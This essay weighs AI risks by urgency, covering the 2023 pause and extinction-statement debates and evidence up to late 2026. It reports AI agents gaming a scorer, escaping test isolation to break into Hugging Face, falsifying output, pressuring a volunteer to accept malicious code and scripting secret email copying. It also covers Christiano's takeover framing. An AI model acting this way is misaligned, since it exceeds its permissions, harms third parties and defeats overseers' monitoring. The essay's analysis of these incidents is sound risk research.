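# Ranking AI risks by urgency: misuse, job loss and loss of control

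## The competing harms and how the argument over them began

People who agree that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous often disagree about which danger to deal with first. Four harms come up in most of these disputes: deliberate misuse of AI, job loss, loss of human control over AI, and the damage that existing systems already do. Researchers, executives, journalists and legislators argued publicly about which should come first through much of 2023. The argument resumed in September 2026 with a far larger audience.

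### Four harms

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example in fraud, cyberattacks or weapons work. A common example is a scammer who phones with a cloned copy of a relative's voice and asks for money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, reports that many of the tools for misuse cost little or nothing, require no technical skill and let the user stay anonymous. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarised the report for its members.

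Job loss covers lost employment, missed hiring and lower pay caused by AI doing work that employers used to pay people for. Missed hiring is the hardest to see because nobody is dismissed. For example, a design agency might make its draft illustrations with an image generator and so never advertise a junior post. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the same review, reported early signs that demand for entry-level workers in creative professions is falling, though overall employment may not shrink.

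Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they can no longer correct or stop it. Everyday examples are harder to find, because people can usually stop software that misbehaves. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) retells a small case that comes closest. Developers trained a program to collect points in a racing game, assuming that it would learn to win the race, but it learned to go round in circles picking up points. This gap between the goal a system pursues and the goal its developers intended is called misalignment. The developers could still switch the program off, so they had not lost control of it. They would have lost control if the program had been able to prevent them from switching it off.

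Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, false information and loss of privacy. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot about the notice period on a flat and act on a rule it invented.

The fourth group, present harms, fits awkwardly with the others. Misuse, job loss and loss of control are sorted by cause and present harms by date, so the groups overlap. The cloned-voice scam, for example, is both misuse and a present harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts only by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control and ordinary unreliability) and systemic risks (which include effects on the labour market). It has no heading for present harms. Because of this overlap, someone who wants present harms first may be willing to put fraud or lost jobs near the top. Such a person usually wants to rank existential risk lower. This is the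 risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Most people who warn of existential risk have loss of control in mind, though some also mean a weapon that a person builds with AI's help.

### What a ranking decides

Society can address several harms at once, but money, staff, legislative time and press attention are limited. A foundation that pays for another study of deepfakes has less left for research on misalignment, and a legislature that has time for only one AI bill in a session has to choose which harms to address. The philosopher Huw Price, who thinks that both near and distant dangers deserve work, concedes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that time and money are finite, so somebody has to allocate them.

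Another reason to rank the harms, less to do with budgets, is that a remedy for one can make another worse. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, worried that the rules industry leaders were proposing against future rogue systems would cement those leaders' power. If they are right, adding more of every remedy is not neutral, and a government has to decide which harm concerns it more.

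Lazar and colleagues also distinguished importance from urgency, a distinction that much of the later argument blurs. They wrote that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent" than extinction. Importance is how much is at stake. Urgency is how soon work on a harm must start for the remedy to be ready in time, so it depends on how long the remedy takes as well as on when the harm will arrive. Suppose a wave of voice scams will arrive this year, and banks can blunt it in a month with a call-back rule. Suppose also that a system nobody can control is ten years off, and the treaty needed to prevent it would take ten years to negotiate. Negotiations would then have to start now, even though the scams will arrive first. In ordinary speech, however, "urgent" tends to mean "happening now or soon", and Lazar and colleagues mostly use it that way. Much of the quarrel comes from people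 hearing the word in one sense and answering in the other.

Five criteria recur when people defend an order of priority. Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Probability is how likely it is. Time horizon is how soon people expect it. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. Those who argued over priorities in 2023 focused on severity, probability and time horizon, and mentioned tractability and neglectedness only in passing.

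### The pause letter of March 2023

The dispute took its present shape with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed at first, and the count later passed 31,000.

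Oddly, the letter does not rank the risks it raises. Its best-known passage contains four questions, about propaganda, automating away all the jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and losing control of civilisation, and gives none of them priority. The policy requests are just as mixed: watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm, audits, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic disruption.

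Four researchers whose work the letter cited replied on 31 March. Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, and the DAIR Institute (2023) published their statement. They agreed with the call for watermarks and that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, but they called the rest fearmongering and hype. They said talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do, leads people to trust the output too much, and shifts blame from the companies to the machines. They traced such talk to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now, which they called a dangerous ideology. The harms they considered real were the exploitation of workers, data taken without permission,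 a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and a say for the people the systems affect, from gig workers to migrants at automated borders.

Mitchell went further in an interview for Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said the letter "asserts a set of priorities" that suits the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

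The four authors' claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is too strong, since the letter mentions propaganda, jobs and liability. They had a better case about its central demand, because a pause on training anything larger than GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 and every smaller system in use, along with whatever harm they were doing. So Mitchell was right that the letter contained a ranking, though it was in the proposed remedy.

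### The extinction statement

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should recognise when science fiction is dressed up as science, and that the present risks were "real and here now".

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin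 of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 names.

The single-sentence statement was narrower than the March letter and more openly comparative. It left out jobs and propaganda and placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged that people were already discussing many "important and urgent" risks from AI and said the signatories wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that governments and industry should address malicious use and misinformation as well as the threat to human existence. He wanted work to start early because the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and he thought institutions should exist before the danger does.

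Lazar and colleagues published their objection the same day. They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. In their view, if the signatories believe that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything to governments. If they do not, and runaway AI still depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, then harms that people can reduce today should come first. They added that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably do sooner, which puts misuse ahead of loss of control on timing alone.

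The dilemma is a good one, but it leaves out a possible position. A signatory could hold that the danger is fifteen years away and that the institutions to meet it will take fifteen years to build. This person would have good reason to start building them now but none to shut anything down today. Lazar and colleagues partly allow for this, since they also wanted institutions that would prepare society for new risks. They argued that the way to build these institutions is to practise on the harms already here. This claim about tractability may well be correct, but it does not follow from the dilemma.

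Others questioned the motives behind the warning. On the day of the statement, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy, since saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. That suspicion is more plausible for a chief executive with something to sell than for Hinton, who had just given up his job.

### Nature's editorial

In the summer *Nature*'s editors took the critics' side. Price quotes their editorial, titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They also thought it helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

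Price's reply, published the following year, turned the charge of irresponsibility back on *Nature*'s editors. He argued that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Dismissing a real catastrophe does vastly more harm than worrying about a false one, so the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss the worry, and he thought the editors could not have had the expertise to meet it. He called their dismissiveness "little short of reckless" and compared it to the reaction of NASA officials who, the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, said they were appalled at the engineers who advised a delay.

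This is persuasive as a rule about which risks not to ignore, but much weaker as a rule about which to address first, because a risk can deserve serious attention and still rank below three others. Price seems to accept this. He recommends a research community that works on both kinds of danger, and Brauner and Chan (2023) had made a similar plea for talking about both in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*.

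The remaining disagreement is partly factual. Bender, Gebru, *Nature*'s editors and many others assume that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. This is plausible because newspapers have limited front-page space, but it could be false if alarm about one danger makes people more willing to regulate the whole industry. Neither "Stochastic Parrots" nor Lazar and colleagues measured the effect.

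For a while the critics seemed to be getting their way. In July 2025 Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted that policymakers had moved away from existential risk at that year's AI summit in Paris. It called this "all to the good", arguing that AI firms were not close to building anything that could threaten humanity and that there was plenty of time. That premise soon looked outdated. In September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described a year of dramatic gains in autonomy, cyber capability and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

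### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

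Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that both men said current models could not do it. Their position amounts to an answer to the question Lazar and colleagues had asked three years earlier: existing systems could not, but their successors quite possibly could, and soon.

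Politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence.

The accusations of 2023 returned almost unchanged. Some commentators saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. That charge is harder to apply to Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, made the more practical complaint that Coxon gave no documents, named no project to stop and proposed no law. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Bender objected to how the news was deciding who counts as an expert. The article again described present harms, from stolen intellectual property to displaced workers, and treated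 extinction as a distraction from them.

Narayanan returned to the subject too, in the newsletter he co-writes, AI as Normal Technology. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* proposes that the warnings are sincere but mistaken. It points out that when AI agents broke into outside computer systems that summer, the press produced "a smattering of headlines", far fewer than Coxon got for a prediction. The article takes this as evidence that talk of extinction crowds out better-grounded concerns. The comparison is suggestive, but the article gives no count of headlines and also offers another explanation, which is that hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people.

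The size of Coxon's audience does not show that he was right, either. Lichtenberg (whose article discloses that Fortune's journalists used generative AI in their research) describes how a belief can spread because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true. He also thinks the public was already receptive. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent of respondents had said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices. Axios noted that Americans had begun to sour on AI over jobs and power bills long before extinction became a mainstream topic.

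## What has been observed of each harm by late 2026

Coxon published no documents and his critics cited few numbers, but by the end of 2026 both sides had a fair amount of evidence available. It includes real-world events, the behavior of AI systems in tests, and forecasts. A test shows what a system can do under conditions the tester chose, so it is a poor guide to how often the same thing will happen elsewhere. Present harms have by definition already happened, so the open questions are about misuse, job loss and loss of control.

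### Misuse in cyberattacks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which its model Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation on its own. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which had misled Claude about who was using it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic made the case public that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and the law firm Paul, Weiss summarised it for clients in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

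These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. The percentage describes how people and the model divided the work, not how much damage they did. A state-backed group could presumably have hacked without Claude, so the case is evidence that AI saves skilled attackers effort, but not that it enables amateurs to carry out similar attacks.

The frequency of such attacks is harder to establish. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, lists codes for 37 groups alongside Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, but a company that looks harder will find more. According to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that malicious use "remains difficult to assess" because of a lack of systematic data on how widespread and severe it is.

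Two cases from the autumn of 2026 would be more alarming if confirmed. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an investigation by Spain's data protection agency into a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and works through many steps without a person approving each one. The breach was misuse if a criminal directed the agent, but belongs under loss of control if the agent strayed from an innocent task. In the other case, David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN that a swarm of agents had stolen data from one of his customers and encrypted its entire file system within 14 minutes. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data*, an entry in a log of AI incidents, notes that nobody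 has independently verified his account and that the company remains unnamed.

Tests fill some of the gap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how well AI agents can attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that an agent works alone over many steps towards a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI switches off the developers' filters against misuse and has often allowed internet access, to find out the most a model can do. Its results are therefore closer to what a government with privileged access could achieve than to what an ordinary customer could.

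AI models have quickly become better at such tests. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that its own evaluations showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months. According to an early December 2026 headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, a news feed, OpenAI models had cracked the hardest UK cybersecurity test. The headline fits the trend but is weak evidence, because it gives no score or test conditions.

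### Misuse in biology

The usual fear about biological weapons is that a chatbot could coach an untrained person through work that used to require a specialist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory rather than with written questions, in the largest public randomised trial of its kind.

The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked without instruction in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The people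 who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Only four participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. The AI group also succeeded at this about six days sooner. When the researchers split the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, 21 of these were reached by more people in the AI group than in the other.

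Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a much larger effect looks unlikely.

The trial leaves open the possibility that AI helps. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. In both cases AI roughly doubles the success rate, and the trial's interval includes a doubling. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It did show that the work is hard. About one in twenty of the people with AI finished, when the panel had expected about one in four.

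Whether the finding holds for the models of late 2026 depends on why the help was so modest. Part of the problem was manual skill, which a better chatbot may not improve much. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But the models also gave wrong technical recommendations, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in August, late in the trial. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

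The trial may also overstate what an amateur could do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did each step separately instead of completing one project from start to finish.

### Job loss

The most discussed evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data on millions of US workers from ADP, a payroll company, up to June 2026. It found no sign of job losses across the whole economy, but it did find that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

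The 19 per cent is the gap between young people's employment in the more exposed occupations and in the rest, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. The study's summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), gives the components in a footnote. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a shortfall of 19 per cent. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the other occupations. Most of the change also came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and base pay has changed little.

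Some details do suggest that AI is a cause. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has widened since. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Young workers have also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks, which language models learn most easily.

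Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, called the diagnosis flawed and argued that the pattern has a more plausible cause than AI. Fortune (2026) reported that such criticism began as soon as the first version of the Stanford study came out in August 2025. Google sells AI, so it has some interest in the answer, but the objection is serious. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and firms that had over-hired during the pandemic may have cut back on beginners first.

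Remote work is another possible explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly desk jobs, which people can also do from home, and a firm whose staff work from home may find beginners harder to train. In a study that only compared exposed with unexposed occupations, this could easily look like an effect of AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates, and when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The gap also kept widening well after rates had peaked. Remote work alone would not obviously explain why the declines are concentrated in jobs where AI replaces tasks rather than assists with them.

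Even so, they do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause, and they give substantial reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they control for education, which suggests that part of it reflects a poor market for graduates in general. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

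Other data have not settled the matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite government administrative data, which Tucker analysed at the US Census Bureau, as showing broadly similar patterns by age and industry. Those patterns are raw, so they support the existence of a gap but don't identify its cause. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That date fits the AI explanation slightly poorly, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Much of this research also can't identify a cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes how several of the best-known studies combine a measure of an occupation's exposure to AI with its recent employment, which yields only correlations. Firms' own records of which posts they decided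 not to fill, and why, would be better evidence, but few firms have reason to publish them.

Mass unemployment from AI is still a forecast. Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan, warned at the World Economic Forum in 2026 of "civil unrest" unless governments and companies soften AI's effect on the job market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by ASIS International, estimates that around 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones are exposed to general-purpose AI. These figures don't measure job losses, because exposed jobs include those that AI will make easier or better paid. The effect on jobs depends on how the technology develops and how quickly workers and firms adapt.

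### Loss of control: the Hugging Face incident

Until the summer of 2026, the case for worrying about loss of control rested mostly on laboratory demonstrations and argument. That July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

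Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

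Many of the agents had an impossible task and began looking for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had inferred that it would check whether they had cheated, but OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

This is the same kind of misalignment as in the racing game, which OpenAI also uses as an illustration, but here the agents' written reasoning shows that some of them noticed the problem. One noted that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised and possibly risky, and went ahead because of the goal. That is hard to explain as a failure to understand the instructions.

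The agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reported that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified output, but the falsifications were small trials that anyone could easily notice.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. Agents had left unauthorised messages for one another during training as early as May, and one internal team saw some of this late that month. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to the break-in the next day. It later isolated the main model responsible and delayed some training.

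OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test. The activity came mainly from an unreleased internal research model, with roughly 5 per cent from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and they described these tools as often unreliable. They say that, except where they flagged it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

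Some people suspected that the break-in was a publicity stunt. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow News in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first announcement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may be right about the tone, but the victim reported the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it, so a planned stunt seems unlikely.

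### Other agent incidents

A second case came to light the same month, in a government laboratory. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a cyber test. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the volunteer in charge to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI shut down the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

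One run in 35 went wrong with GPT-5.6 Sol, and nine in 43, or about one in five, with Mythos 5. These counts are hard to interpret as rates because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs a faulty prompt suggested that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in some properly configured runs, so the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation. AISI also could not tell how far the main agent believed the situation was fictional.

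More cases emerged in the autumn. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists agents that gained access to Australia's Medicare statistics service and a research organisation's non-public data, and one that altered an outside party's database. All of these incidents happened during training or evaluation. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

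Nobody has a reliable count of incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, lists 59 that were publicly reported between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them, so many events from the autumn would not yet have reached the list. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* claims that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but it names no source.

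### How much control was lost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a full loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. Experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss was, and some thought it implausible. More than 100 experts worked on the report under Yoshua Bengio. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) dates its release to 3 February, five months before the Hugging Face break-in.

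The July incident does not strictly contradict this. *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, points out that the February judgement concerned a situation in which regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. One intrusion by a research model falls far short of that. The article adds that the judgement describes the systems of its time and needs revising as evidence arrives.

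Another body, co-chaired by Bengio, has begun that revision. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published on 21 September, found that three conditions for loss of control had coincided in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The 40-member panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Bengio also chaired the February report, so the two are not fully independent, but the shift in emphasis over seven months is still notable.

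The disagreement is partly about what "loss of control" means. For the panel, it includes any situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, and the word "reliably" makes that definition easy to meet. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the term about as broadly in November. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes him as saying that such events are already happening, because the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

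The case only partly fits the stricter meaning of loss of control, in which the people responsible can no longer correct or stop a system. For more than a week in July, nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents because nobody there understood what the agents were doing. Once the company noticed, it could shut the tests down. Oversight failed, and the agents did not have to resist anyone. "Temporary and local loss of control" seems a fair description, as long as both adjectives are kept.

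Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, finds the incident more ominous. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that it followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. He says the two main escalations missing were agents treating humans as obstacles to overcome and agents aiming to take over completely. Those are large differences, because they would turn a failure of oversight into a conflict between the agents and humans. He also thinks a swarm of agents might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, but this is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

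### "Near-term" and "long-term"

By late 2026, AI agents acting against their developers' intentions had broken into real companies, on known dates, and left detailed records. The evidence of job loss, which many people consider the most obvious near-term harm, was so far a widening gap for one age group, and its cause was still disputed. These observations fit poorly with much of the 2023 argument over priorities, which assumed that job loss and misuse were close and loss of control was distant.

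That contrast arises partly because some harms are easier to observe than others. Investigators can use the logs from a break-in to trace it to a particular model, whereas economists studying missed hiring have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI. Better evidence of loss of control therefore does not mean that it has been the larger harm so far. AISI found no real-world damage from its incident, but an 11 per cent fall in young people's employment across the most exposed occupations affects a great many people, even if AI accounts for only part of it.

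Lazar and colleagues had expected rogue humans to cause this kind of harm before rogue AI did. They were right about large, well-documented break-ins, but the gap was only about ten months. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025, and the agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026.

It makes more sense to date these harms by size than by type, because the smaller form of each has occurred and the larger has not. There has been AI-assisted espionage, a hiring gap for which AI is one suspected cause, and brief loss of control over some agents. There has been no AI-assisted pandemic, mass unemployment or permanent loss of control. Nobody yet knows how quickly the smaller harms lead to the larger ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they do not know whether the employment gap will accelerate, stabilise or reverse, and AISI cannot yet say how likely the behaviour it saw in its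 agents is outside tests. Someone who prioritises today's harms can still rank loss of control low, but now has to argue that the incidents of 2026 were minor or will not grow, since they can no longer say that nothing of the kind has happened.

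## Ranking by severity and probability

To compare a small harm that is close to certain with a huge one that is unlikely, analysts usually multiply. The expected harm of a risk is its probability times its severity:

expected harm = probability × severity

Ranking risks by severity multiplied by probability is ordinary practice outside AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks this way and divide their effort in proportion. Most of the argument is over the estimates of severity and probability, and a modest change to either can reverse a ranking.

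### An invented example

Suppose that all harm comes in a common unit, and that three of the competing harms have the following values, all of them invented.

| Harm | Probability | Severity (units) | Expected harm (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Misuse | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Loss of control | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |

Ranking by probability puts job loss first, misuse second and loss of control last. Ranking by expected harm reverses the order, with loss of control ahead by a factor of ten. Two people who accept every number in the table can still disagree about which risk comes first if one of them thinks a 1 per cent chance is too small to plan for.

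If the probability of loss of control is instead 0.05 per cent, its expected harm falls from 100 units to 5, and it ranks last, just behind job loss. It ranks first above 0.1 per cent, falls behind misuse below that, and falls behind job loss below 0.06 per cent. No forecaster can distinguish a probability of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.06 per cent for an event that has never occurred.

Severity matters just as much. With the probability of loss of control back at 1 per cent, cutting its severity from 10,000 units to 500 also puts it last. Disagreement about severity is partly moral. If extinction is bad only because of the people it kills, it is roughly eight times as bad as a disaster that kills a billion. Also counting everyone who would otherwise have been born makes it thousands or millions of times as bad. Gebru and her co-authors objected to this longtermist view in 2023. It can put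 loss of control back on top even at a probability of 0.05 per cent, where any severity above 20,000 units is enough to rank above misuse.

The table also simplifies by giving each harm a single severity. A category can include harms of many severities, and its expected harm is the sum of each one's probability times its severity. If misuse carried a 90 per cent chance of fraud causing 5 units of harm, as well as its 10 per cent chance of a 100-unit disaster, its expected harm would be 4.5 + 10, or 14.5 units.

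### The MIT FutureTech expert study

People who argue about priorities seldom write down numbers like these. Saeri and colleagues, from the MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland, persuaded 272 specialists from 37 countries to do so and published the results in June 2026.

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and then can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements caused only by different readings of a definition. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts finished all of them. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its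 design, but the researchers state that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

The questionnaire covered 24 risks, from discrimination to environmental harm. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the five years to 2030. The experts first assumed "business as usual", in which companies and governments would keep their existing practices and add no new precautions against AI. The scale they used, published by MIT FutureTech, includes these thresholds for physical and financial harm.

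| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
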